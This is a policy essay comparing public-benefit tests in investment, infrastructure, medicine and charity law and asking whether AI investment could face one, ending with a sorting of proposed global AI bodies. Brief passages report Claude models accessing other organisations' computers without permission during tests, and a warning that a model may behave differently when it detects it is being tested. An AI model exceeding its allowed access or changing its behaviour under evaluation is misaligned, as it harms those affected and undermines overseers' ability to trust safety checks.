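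Saskatchewan's premier, Brad Wall, had campaigned against the bid. He feared for the province's royalties and complained that BHP showed little commitment to keeping potash prices high. High prices raise the province's royalties but hurt farmers who buy fertiliser, so whether the bid was a net benefit depended partly on whose benefit the minister counted. Wall also called the company a "strategic resource". Clement insisted that this idea, which does not appear in the Act, had played no part in the decision, but the agriculture minister, Gerry Ritz, said that it had.

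The other refusal, in 2008, stopped an American company from buying the space division of MacDonald, Dettwiler and Associates, which ran satellites that monitor Canada's north. Observers suspected that the government's real concern was security. Canada had no formal security review at the time and added one in 2009. That review now stops more deals than the benefit test does. In the year to March 2025, ministers approved all ten applications for net-benefit review, after an average of 102 days. In the same year, 30 investments went through extended security reviews. Investors withdrew nine of them, and the government ordered one business to wind up (Fasken's *Key Takeaways from the Annual Report* (2026)).

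A low refusal rate could mean that the test is weak, that buyers improve their offers until they pass, or that bad bids are never made. According to the Davies guide, government policy or early feedback may have put off some buyers before any formal decision, which supports the last possibility. One such policy, from July 2024, allows foreign takeovers of large Canadian critical-minerals companies only "in the most exceptional of circumstances". Assaf and McGillis could not say how much investment the refusals had deterred.

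In 2008 an official review panel proposed that the government should have to find a deal "contrary to Canada's national interest" before blocking it, according to Mondaq's *Canada's Competition Policy Review Panel Recommends Major Changes*. Canada has kept the burden on the buyer, who must show a benefit. Bishop (2016), in *A Rule of Reason for Inward FDI*, objected that this test presumes foreign firms do harm and so encourages protectionism. Assaf and McGillis wanted to keep it, arguing that any new standard would be just as hard to define and would throw away years of practice.

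### New Zealand's retreat from its benefit test

New Zealand's Overseas Investment Act 2005 generally required foreign buyers of sensitive land to show that the purchase would benefit the country, but New Zealand has largely dropped this requirement. Decision-makers considered jobs, exports and new capital, as well as the environment, public access, historic sites and New Zealanders' participation. The test for large areas of farmland was stricter.

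In 2012 New Zealand's High Court ruled that ministers should judge the benefit of a foreign investment by comparing the future with the investment to the future without it. Ministers had allowed the Chinese company Shanghai Pengxin to buy 16 dairy farms whose owners, the Crafar family, had gone into receivership, and rival local bidders sued. The ministers had compared the farms before and after the investment, which credited the buyer with improvements that any competent new owner would have made. After the ruling, they reconsidered and approved the sale again.

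Three years later, ministers refused the same company's NZ$88 million purchase of Lochinver Station, a large sheep and cattle farm. Officials had recommended approval, but ministers were not satisfied that the benefit would be substantial. The with-and-without comparison is better economics, but it makes applicants speculate about rival owners who may not exist. In 2021 Parliament replaced it with a comparison against the land's current state.

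The larger change came in the New Zealand Parliament's *Overseas Investment (National Interest Test and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025*, which became law on 19 December 2025. For most assets, it merges the three tests of national interest, benefit to New Zealand, and the investor's character and competence into one national-interest test. Farmland, fishing quota and residential land keep their existing routes to consent, according to LINZ, the land agency that runs the system. For other assets, officials look for risks to the national interest, and if they find none, the buyer no longer has to prove a benefit.

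The New Zealand Government argued that countries compete for capital and that faster consent for low-risk deals would attract more of it. David Seymour, the associate finance minister, blamed New Zealand's investment regime, one of the most restrictive in the OECD, for "lost opportunities, lower productivity, and stagnant wages", quoted in AmCham New Zealand's *Overseas investment reform enables more jobs and growth* (2025). Most decisions must now take no more than 15 working days.

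The ranking is weak evidence for such a large claim, because a restrictive country can be poor for other reasons. Assaf and McGillis had already complained that the OECD's index made Canada look more restrictive than countries that turn investors away informally. Mondaq's *New Ministerial Direction Under the Overseas Investment Act* warns that ministers could still block a deal for political reasons an investor can't predict, because the Act does not strictly define the national interest. Moving the burden of proof to the state has made ordinary purchases easier, but contested ones are no less political.

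### Certificates for pipelines and hospitals

The American certificate laws apply to domestic builders as well as foreign ones. Under the Natural Gas Act of 1938, a company needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to build an interstate natural gas pipeline, and the commission must find that the "public convenience and necessity" requires the project. A certificate also lets the company take private land along the route in exchange for compensation, which is a strong reason to ask for proof of a public need.

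Under a policy that FERC adopted in 1999, a gas pipeline's builder must first show that existing customers won't subsidise the project. The commission then weighs the project's public benefits, such as meeting demand or lowering costs, against harm to landowners, rival pipelines and their customers. Builders usually show demand with contracts in which gas shippers reserve space in the pipeline. FERC approves more than 99 per cent of applications. In 2016 it turned down the Pacific Connector pipeline in Oregon, whose backers had not signed up customers. It approved a later version in 2020, but the developer abandoned the project in 2021.

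A contract is good evidence of demand only if the two parties are independent. Spire, a gas company in Missouri, won a certificate for a new pipeline largely because of a contract with its own sister company. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the certificate because the commission had not checked whether that contract reflected real demand. The pipeline was already in service by then.

State certificate-of-need laws apply a similar test to hospitals and other health providers, and economists have studied them much more closely. A provider must prove to a state board that the community needs a new facility or a major expansion. Some boards also require care for poor patients. A provider that ignores the law can lose its licence, and some states impose penalties of up to around $5 million. New York passed the first of these laws in 1964. At the time, insurers often reimbursed hospitals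 for whatever they spent, so an unnecessary ward or scanner raised everybody's bills. A federal law of 1974 pushed nearly every state to adopt a programme. Congress repealed it in 1986, and a number of states then dropped their own laws.

*Certificate of need laws* (Conover and Bailey, 2020) was the first systematic review of the evidence on these laws. Conover and Bailey searched seven databases for work published up to 2010, screened 939 separate articles, added others from experts and web searches, and ended with 90. They gave more weight to recent studies and to those that addressed the problem that states with these laws may differ from other states for unrelated reasons.

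The studies disagree about how the laws affect deaths and access to care. Of those on deaths, nearly all about heart surgery, three found that the laws reduced mortality, five found no effect and three found an increase. On access to care, nine found an improvement, two found no effect and sixteen found a deterioration, but almost every study defined access differently. The effect on deaths also seemed to depend on how strict the laws were. Among older heart-bypass patients, Conover and Bailey estimated that deaths were 7.3 per 1,000 lower in states with strict laws and 4.9 per 1,000 higher in states with looser ones.

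Conover and Bailey then converted the effects into money for 2008. Benefits came to $3.6 billion and costs to $3.9 billion, so costs exceeded benefits by about $302 million a year, or 8 per cent. The estimate is very uncertain. Costs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 3.34 times the benefits, and they put the chance that benefits exceed costs at 54 per cent. The average is still negative because the possible losses are larger than the possible gains, with a range from a net gain to society of $3.6 billion a year to a net loss of $6.0 billion.

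The review is weak evidence that the laws fail. It stops in 2010, bases its estimate of what applicants spend on compliance on a single state, Washington, and includes one old study of hospital deaths in its total at a quarter of its full weight. It is equally weak evidence that the laws work, and after half a century of use there is still no clear evidence that they improve health or save money.

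Competition regulators suspect that the boards protect existing hospitals. A board deciding whether the community needs another hospital will hear most from the hospitals that would lose patients to it. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department concluded that the laws generally fail to contain costs and risk entrenching dominant providers. *Medicaid Payments and Outcomes for Pediatric Dental Surgical Procedures*, a study of where children have dental surgery, also lists capture of the boards by existing facilities as a possible barrier to new ones.

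### The requirement that medicines work

The most demanding benefit test in general use applies to drugs. From 1938, an American manufacturer had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a drug also works. The agency now has to approve each drug before sale. Manufacturers must provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies, normally trials that compare patients taking the drug with similar patients who are not.

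The only benefit a drug's maker must prove is the effect it claims for a particular use, and the agency weighs that effect against the drug's risks. The maker does not have to show that the drug is affordable, that patients lack alternatives or, in general, that it is better than existing treatments.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the law's cost in a 1973 paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Companies introduced about 40 new chemical drugs a year in the decade or so before the law and about 16 a year in the years after it. Peltzman's statistical model, which predicted new drugs from the earlier size of the market, forecast no such fall, so he attributed the whole gap to the law. He then estimated what patients had lost in useful drugs and what they had saved by not buying useless ones, and found that the savings were small. He concluded that, on balance,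 the law cost consumers as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their prescriptions.

His critics disputed both parts of the calculation. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so the law can't explain the whole decline. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had no equivalent requirement for most of the 1960s. In their 1978 study, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than the American figures alone suggest.

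In 1975, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins disputed Peltzman's estimate of the law's benefits. He had inferred the value of drugs from what people bought, but patients and doctors often can't tell whether a drug works, which was the reason for the law. The FDA's review of drugs that reached the market between 1938 and 1962 supports their doubt. By 1984, the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Since almost a third of the products reviewed did not work, the market was hardly removing such drugs by itself, though Peltzman could answer that many of them sold little.

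Refusal rates can mislead, as figures from the American biotechnology industry for 2011 to 2020 show. The Food and Drug Administration eventually approved about 90 per cent of the drugs that companies submitted, but only about 8 per cent of those that entered human trials were approved. Companies drop most failures themselves once they see the trial results. Canada's ministers also approve nearly every bid that reaches them, but they have no comparable record of the bids that were abandoned earlier.

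### Public benefit in English charity law

English judges have been deciding what counts as a public benefit for centuries. Under the Charities Act 2011, a charity in England and Wales must have only charitable purposes. Each purpose must fit one of 13 descriptions, such as relieving poverty or advancing education or health, and must be for the public benefit. Courts once tended to presume that some purposes, including education and religion, benefited the public. Parliament abolished that presumption in 2006, so every applicant must now be able to show the benefit.

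The Charity Commission, which registers charities, divides the public benefit requirement into two parts. The benefit must be identifiable, and harm must not outweigh it. The benefit must also reach the public in general or a sufficient section of the public, and individuals may gain privately only as an incidental result.

Three cases show how the public-benefit test for charities works in practice. In 1947 the House of Lords denied charitable status to the National Anti-Vivisection Society, because the harm to medical research from ending animal experiments would outweigh the moral gain the society hoped for. In *Oppenheim v Tobacco Securities Trust* (1951), the same court rejected a fund to educate the children of a tobacco group's employees. The group had more than 110,000 employees, but the court treated them as a private class because their link was a shared employer. In 2011 a tribunal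 held that private schools charging high fees could not exclude the poor entirely and had to give them more than a token benefit, but that trustees could decide what to provide beyond that minimum. It also found parts of the Charity Commission's guidance wrong.

Charity law therefore has rules on whether harms count against a benefit and how many people must share it, questions that the Canadian factors leave to a minister. It is much less strict about results. The test applies mainly to a charity's purposes, so an organisation with an excellent purpose and poor management can pass. Trustees have to report each year on what they have done for the public, but they don't have to prove that it worked. An organisation that fails the test can usually carry on as an ordinary company without charitable status and its tax reliefs. The consequences of failure are therefore much milder than for a drug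 maker, which cannot sell a product that fails.

### The rule that already binds AI investors

American investors in AI already face a legal test, but it concerns security and applies only to investments in certain foreign developers. The Treasury's outbound investment rule (31 CFR Part 850), which took effect in January 2025, covers investments in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI.

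The rule bans Americans from investing in a covered company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The limit is 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The rule also bans investment in systems of any size designed exclusively or intended for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Investors must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing a deal that involves a model trained with more than 10²³ operations that the ban doesn't cover, or some systems meant for uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots. Most purchases of publicly traded shares are exempt.

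Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The Act extends the programme to more countries and technologies, and the law firm Pillsbury lists high-performance computing and hypersonic systems among the additions. The Treasury has until March 2027 to issue regulations implementing the changes, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

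Investors must find out for themselves whether a deal is banned, and officials do not normally judge its merits. A fund that wanted to back a Chinese cancer-detection model above the upper computing limit could not make the deal legal by proving that it would help patients, unless the Treasury granted a rare exemption in the national interest. A fund backing an app in Ohio would have nothing to report, even if the app were useless. The rule still shows that a government can define a class of AI investments precisely enough to ban some of them, partly by counting computing operations, which are easier to measure than benefits.

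### How the laws compare

The laws differ most in the evidence they accept. Only the drug rule makes applicants run an experiment that could prove them wrong, since the FDA requires controlled trials. FERC has often settled for contracts, Canadian ministers rely on promises, and the Charity Commission looks mainly at an organisation's stated purposes.

| Law | Who must pass | What counts | When | Who proves what | Who decides, and the sanction |
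|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, net benefit | Foreign buyers of large businesses | Six economic and policy factors | Before purchase, with later checks on promises | Buyer shows a likely net benefit | Minister; refusal, fines or forced sale |
| New Zealand, benefit test (now mainly farmland) | Overseas buyers | Economic, environmental and other gains | Before purchase | Buyer shows a benefit | Ministers or LINZ; refusal |
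| US gas pipelines | Builders of interstate lines | Public need, weighed against harm to landowners, customers and rivals | Before construction | Builder shows need | FERC; no right to build or take land |
| US certificate of need | Health providers that open or expand | Community need | Before opening or expansion | Provider shows need | State board; refusal, fines or loss of licence |
| US medicines | Manufacturers | The claimed medical effect, weighed against risks | Before sale | Manufacturer shows the effect in controlled studies | FDA; no sale |
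| English charity law | Organisations seeking charitable status | Listed purposes that benefit the public | At registration, with yearly reports | Applicant shows public benefit | Charity Commission and courts; no charitable status |
| US outbound investment | US investors in certain Chinese technology firms | Security only: end use and training compute | Before a banned deal, or within 30 days after a notifiable one | Investor works out which category applies | Treasury; ban, fines or forced sale |

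## Whether a benefit test would work for AI investment

No government yet makes every AI investor prove a public benefit, so nobody can point to results. The case for such a test is an argument with four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Markets do not make investors bear the costs that AI imposes on other people.
2. The moment of investment is a good point for the state to intervene.
3. Officials can judge the benefit of an investment in advance.
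4. The test would change what companies build, and not merely where they build it.

If the premise about costs is false, the state has no reason to intervene. If it is true but one of the other premises is false, the state has a reason to intervene, but a benefit test is the wrong tool.

### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that a business imposes on outsiders without compensating them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists eight that AI may produce, from higher utility bills to catastrophic accidents. The bills are the easiest to trace. A utility has to plan its grid for the power it expects a new data centre to need. If the centre then uses less, the utility may, with its regulator's approval, recover the cost from other customers, so households can pay more without using more power. AEP Ohio told its residential customers to expect their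 bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of data centres.

Safety may suffer for a similar reason, since a developer pays for precautions that mostly protect other people. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, argues that without regulation developers will probably spend too little on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and as more companies enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Once there are enough of them, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, explains that a catastrophe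 would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Defenders of markets reply that investors already punish recklessness. Mansabdar, in *Making AI Equitable Requires Markets and Governments to Share the Gains*, points out that some bonds linked to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, yield around 15 per cent because the debt will outlast the chips it pays for. But those lenders are worried about their own money, and they lose nothing if a borrower raises its neighbours' bills and repays on time. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposes insurance, auditing, procurement rules and due diligence as ways to align profit with good behaviour. An insurer would charge for harm to others, but only for harm that a court would make the company pay for.

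A more damaging objection is that the costs are real but a tax would deal with them better. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the grid capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. That deals with much of the problem without requiring officials to decide whether any data centre is worthwhile. A public-benefit test could do worse, because a project with large enough benefits elsewhere would pass and leave its neighbours with the higher bills.

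Taxing a harm requires measuring it, however, and Faivre and Cen find measurement problems with all eight externalities. They think privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates for taxation, and they call estimates of catastrophic risk inherently speculative. A tax on harm would also ignore the benefits that investors don't collect, such as the time a patient saves when a clinic works faster. So the premise about costs is sound, but it supports a test mainly for harms that a tax can't price, and officials would find those harms the hardest to weigh.

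### The moment when the money moves

A government has bargaining power before an investor has spent anything, and Malaysia uses it more deliberately than most countries. In June 2026 it said it would ensure that each AI investment brought economic benefits from its first day (Ahmad Tarmizi, *Malaysia perketat penilaian pelaburan AI*, 2026). In November the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, described the conditions on a $15 billion investment by Google: 600 million ringgit ($146 million) for water infrastructure in the state of Negeri Sembilan, and advanced AI training for 1,000 young Malaysians (Anews, *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens*, 2026).

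The water money is only about 1 per cent of the investment, but it is a definite sum that the government would have struggled to get once Google had finished building. In Britain, opponents of a 450-megawatt data centre on a derelict factory site in North Wales complain that the plans offer residents no clear and lasting benefit, according to TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*. Their petition has more than 26,000 signatures.

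None of these benefits depends on what the AI does, and investors know less about that than developers do. About 61 per cent of all venture capital went to AI in 2025, yet investors have no common way to judge whether an AI company is trustworthy, according to *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* (Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues, 2026). If investors had to prove a public benefit, most would probably submit whatever the company wrote for them.

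Gayatri Khandhadai, who works on technology at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, would answer that waiting is worse, because regulators who react to each new harm never catch up. In *Why regulation is essential to tame tech's rush for AI*, Khandhadai (2025) considers companies and investors the best placed to anticipate harm. Officials could also ask for evidence from one venture round before they allowed the next. That wouldn't help with a data centre, where most of the money is spent before there are any results. A test at the time of investment is therefore much better suited to securing promises about water, power and training than to judging models.

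### Judging the benefit in advance

Canada's ministers know what a steelmaker or a potash mine does, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use, and people with strong reasons to forecast its effects disagree about them. Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, is sure that AI investment will deliver significant benefits, but says that "we cannot predict the ultimate winners and losers" (International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI*).

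Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* describes three scenarios for the US economy that Anthropic published two months before it went public. In the mildest, AI adds about as much to growth as the internet did around 2000. In the middle one, growth doubles. In the most extreme, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, which would double its size in about five years. Nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030 in that scenario, and labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If a leading developer can't say whether its technology will be ordinary or unprecedented, an official reading its application won't be able to either.

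The evidence that AI raises productivity is good for single tasks and poor for whole economies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the usual gain at 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 per cent in most workplace experiments. In one of these, more than 5,000 customer-support agents received an AI assistant and became 15 per cent more productive on average, while the less experienced and less skilled among them resolved about 30 per cent more problems an hour (Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*).

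Mansabdar writes that US productivity growth has not clearly departed from its earlier trend since ChatGPT appeared, and that many organisations can't quantify their gains from AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI at work, argues that the gain depends on the people and the organisation, not on the budget for AI tools. The same software could help one hospital and be useless in the next, and the investor would have no way of knowing which hospital would benefit.

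Even the direction of AI's effect on wages is disputed. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured their exposure to AI by how people actually used Claude. After 2023, real pay grew 6.7 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than elsewhere, but they detected no change in employment. They estimate the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

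Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the US broadcaster CNBC. The economist Ben Zipperer considers the sample too small. He also notes that cheaper software could free up money that firms spend on other workers, in which case part of the gap in wage growth would come from those workers' gains. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) likewise finds slower wage growth in exposed jobs, but more than half of the difference dates from 2015–2019, before generative AI, and the remainder is not statistically significant.

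Other studies have reached different results. The job site Indeed found that advertised pay in exposed occupations was 5.7 per cent higher after ChatGPT, or 2.4 per cent once its researchers allowed for seniority (Business Today's *US jobs paradox*). Advertisements cover only people whom employers want to hire, so existing staff could still have been squeezed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. The effect was mostly on jobs rather than pay, the reverse of Apollo's result. Studies from Denmark and Australia found little evidence that AI caused young people's difficulties, and on 14 October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab reported no clear link between AI use and employment (EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*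 (2026)).

Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, argue that AI affects pay first and the structure of firms only later (Radio Radio's *Intelligenza artificiale, "Prima dei posti di lavoro a cadere saranno gli stipendi"* (2026)). If they are right, a public-benefit test that counted only jobs would let through an investment that cut wages while employment held steady.

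Economic theory doesn't settle how AI would affect wages. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages fall during the transition for workers whom AI can replace and rise for those whose work it complements. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) concludes that AI would lower the wage only if firms could replace workers with AI more easily than existing estimates suggest, though pay would lag behind productivity.

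Knowing which jobs a system will affect would not help much either. David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared two jobs that computers changed. Over the past 40 years, employment of accounting clerks in the US fell by 32 per cent and their wages rose by 39 per cent, while employment of inventory clerks rose by 175 per cent and their wages fell by 13 per cent. Autor and Thompson think the outcome depends on whether a technology takes over the expert or the routine part of a job. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a RAND dissertation covering 2005 to 2023, is consistent with this view. It found that exposure to AI was associated with faster wage growth in jobs that consist of analysing information, and with slower wage growth in jobs that consist of influencing and assisting people.

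The best reply is that drug regulators can't predict benefits either, so they require experiments. The customer-support study was an experiment of roughly this kind, and a company selling an AI system to hospitals could run a similar trial before a wider launch. Trials work for a defined use, but not for a $10 billion data centre that has no tenants yet.

Companies already make very large forecasts when they need money. Truthdig reports that Anthropic's filing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, a figure based largely on what the world's knowledge workers earn. A company that can estimate that could presumably also estimate an investment's effect on the public. The difficulty is that much of the opportunity the filing presented to shareholders is money that workers now receive as salaries.

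### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an investor wants to fund an AI system that would bring the public $3 billion in gains, through lower prices, better services and savings for the firms that use it, but would cost workers $1.5 billion in lost wages. The net gain is $1.5 billion, so the investment passes the benefit test.

If the system also has a very small chance of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion, the usual method is to multiply that cost by the probability of the disaster and subtract the result.

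| Added chance of disaster | Gains | Lost wages | Expected cost of disaster | Net result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3bn | $1.5bn | $0 | +$1.5bn | Passes |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | $3bn | $1.5bn | $1bn | +$0.5bn | Passes |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | $3bn | $1.5bn | $10bn | −$8.5bn | Fails |

The investment breaks even if the probability of disaster is 0.015 per cent. The result therefore depends on whether the probability is closer to 0.01 or 0.02 per cent, but nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster even to within a factor of ten. The burden of proof would decide nearly every case, because neither an investor nor a government could prove whether the chance was above or below 0.015 per cent.

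The sums in the example are plausible. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so a loss of $10 trillion corresponds to a million deaths. Jones writes that many experts put the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade at or above the 0.3 per cent mortality risk that Covid-19 posed to Americans. But those estimates cover the technology as a whole, and an investor would need to know how much one project adds to the risk.

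Each investor could also argue that a rival would build the same system anyway, so the project adds almost nothing to the danger. If officials accepted this argument from every investor, every project would pass and the test would not reduce the danger.

Some economists would rather risk regulating too much than too little. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a scheme in which AI companies must buy oversight from private regulators. In the model, overregulation stops being an important worry if the costs that companies don't expect to bear are large, for example 20 per cent of the benefit to society of getting new AI abilities as soon as possible. But according to the paper, the need for the scheme depends on what one believes about AI risk, which the example doesn't estimate. A sensible legislator might deal with disaster through a separate safety rule and leave the public-benefit test to compare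 things like prices and wages.

### What gets built, and where

A strict test in a smaller country would not reach the nearly $600 billion of this year's AI investment that is in the United States (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026). If developers moved abroad and sold their services back, that country would lose the construction jobs but still be exposed to the technology. According to Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, the Trump administration uses a version of this argument against mandatory safety testing, which it says would make America lose the race with China (*Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, The Korea Times). Faivre and Cen also expect a tax on electricity or water to lead some companies to look for cheaper jurisdictions.

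Malaysia's experience suggests that companies will accept some conditions, at least when they cost about 1 per cent of the project. A country with many customers could instead apply the test when the product goes on sale. American drug law works that way, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by moving its factory. But that would test products rather than investments. The alternative is a rule that applies to investment wherever it goes, which needs other governments to cooperate.

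A test on outside funding would miss whatever the largest companies pay for from their own earnings, but that gap has narrowed. Mansabdar describes how the big cloud companies paid for the first stage of the AI boom with cash from their older businesses, then turned to debt and increasingly to shareholders. Truthdig reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle will spend over $800 billion on buildings and equipment this year, for the first time more than all the cash their operations bring in. A test on lenders and new shareholders would therefore catch more than it would have a few years ago, but not necessarily the right projects, because a company could borrow for the data centre that was sure to pass and pay cash for the one that wasn't. To prevent that, the law would have to cover a company's own spending too, and it would then be regulating companies more than investors.

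A test may also help the companies it was meant to restrain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an application costs $5 million in lawyers and consultants. That is 10 per cent of a start-up's $50 million funding round but 0.05 per cent of a $10 billion data centre. The need for chips, data and talent already makes it very hard for new companies to enter the market, and Social Europe warns that a few providers could come to resemble toll roads across the economy. A benefit test that removed the remaining challengers would give those providers more freedom to set prices.

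Having fewer competitors might, however, make the race safer. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, having more companies brings AGI sooner and at greater risk. Extra resources make catastrophe more likely in a crowded race, but they can improve safety when there are few companies, because each can afford to spend on safety as well as speed. A law that cut funding in that case could therefore make things worse. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to the opposite of making every investor pass the same test.

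The model is theoretical, and nobody knows which side of its threshold the real industry is on. Still, a test could change what companies build only if it covered spending from their own cash and a large part of the world market. Even then, the change might not be the one its supporters wanted.

### Versions that require less

Some proposals keep the duty on investors or developers but don't require anyone to forecast a benefit. Khandhadai wants a legal duty of care on AI companies and their investors before products reach the market. They would have to look for likely harm to people and the environment, from the data centre to the finished app, and reduce it. The proposal is modelled on the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which covers human rights and environmental harm along a company's supply and sales chains. An investor who investigated carefully could meet the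 duty even if the forecast turned out wrong, so this approach avoids most of the trouble with prediction. Like a safety test, though, it would allow a harmless product that benefited nobody.

Zhang wants rules for critical AI-safety controls similar to those for financial reporting, with continuous oversight, regular outside audits and regulators investigating serious weaknesses. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the managers of American public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep accounts accurate. Many companies also need an independent auditor to verify that assessment.

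An auditor can check whether a control exists and works today, which is much easier than estimating the odds of a catastrophe. Such checks also suit the kind of failure that has already happened. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models got into other organisations' computers without permission. Investigators traced the incidents to miscommunication between Anthropic and its testing partner and to badly configured test environments. A competent audit might have found these ordinary organisational mistakes.

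The proposal would apply to companies with public investors, so a developer could escape it by staying private. AI-safety auditors also lack standards as well established as those used in financial accounting. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Claude may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem financial auditors don't face. Auditors may also depend on the companies they check. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture plan to invest at least $1 billion each over five years to expand independent AI assessment. The money would be useful, but Anthropic has an interest in how its own models are assessed.

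Congress is considering a weaker measure, the bipartisan AUDIT AI Act, which four senators introduced on 19 November 2026. It would make public companies disclose their AI-related joint ventures, off-balance-sheet debt and risks, and would give the Securities and Exchange Commission 180 days to write the rules (Faisal (2026), in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*). Susan Aaronson, a fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, earlier suggested in the centre's *Can We Have Our AI Cake and Eat It Too?* that the way companies obtain and use data for AI be treated as information that shareholders need. Both proposals would mainly help shareholders.

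The mildest version is voluntary advice, such as the OECD's Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, published in February 2026. It sets out six steps for finding and dealing with the harm that AI systems cause. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidance groups investors with data providers, chip makers and cloud companies, as suppliers of what AI developers need. OECD Watch, which speaks for campaign groups, welcomed the guidance's attention to risk but was disappointed that it leaves out many of the dangers to people and the environment.

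A separate expert group on trustworthy AI investment met on 11 June 2026 under the Global Partnership on AI, a programme of the OECD and other governments. Caira and colleagues, who draw on that meeting, want practical, standardised advice that would help investors tell companies that manage risk well from those that only promise to. This advice could also be useful for a legal test, because ministers, like investors, would need agreed indicators to compare companies.

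The most demanding alternative would require proof of safety instead of benefit. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs CIGI's Global AI Risk Initiative, thinks that many kinds of AI need little or no regulation, but that systems capable of global catastrophe should not "be developed until they are demonstrated to be reliably safe." Under this rule, officials would not have to settle arguments about wages and productivity, but they would still have to judge the probability of disaster, the hardest number to estimate in the worked example. The developer would have to prove that this probability was low for a system that didn't exist yet, so in practice the evidence would have to come from smaller predecessors.

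Anthropic's draft bill, shown to US lawmakers in October 2026, is much gentler on developers. Companies would have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. The government could block a release if it determined that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control (Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). The government would still bear the burden of proof, and it would be blocking a model that had already been built, which could perhaps be stolen or escape the developer's control before any release.

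Cass-Beggs's rule would stop the model earlier, but a single country could enforce it only on developers within its reach. Cass-Beggs therefore called for agreement on a legitimate process for handling the greatest global risks, but expected reaching it to be extremely difficult.

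## Global AI bodies proposed and founded, sorted by their powers

Cass-Beggs's rule would require stopping a developer in any country, and an international body would need powers to do this that governments have never given to anyone in AI. Politicians and journalists also use "global AI regulator" for much weaker bodies, including some that could only hold meetings or write reports. This section sorts the bodies by what each could do if a company or a government refused to cooperate.

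### Six powers

Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at breaking into hospital computers, and plans to release it. An international body might do any of six things, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

- assess the science, by collecting research and publishing what is known about such models;
- host talks, at which governments discuss the model and decide for themselves whether to act;
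- set standards, such as a hacking test before every release, which states or companies then apply themselves;
- certify, by examining a model, company or country that applies and confirming that it meets the standard;
- inspect, by sending its own staff to check, under a right of access that governments accepted in advance;
- forbid or punish, by ordering the company not to release the model or penalising whoever disobeys.

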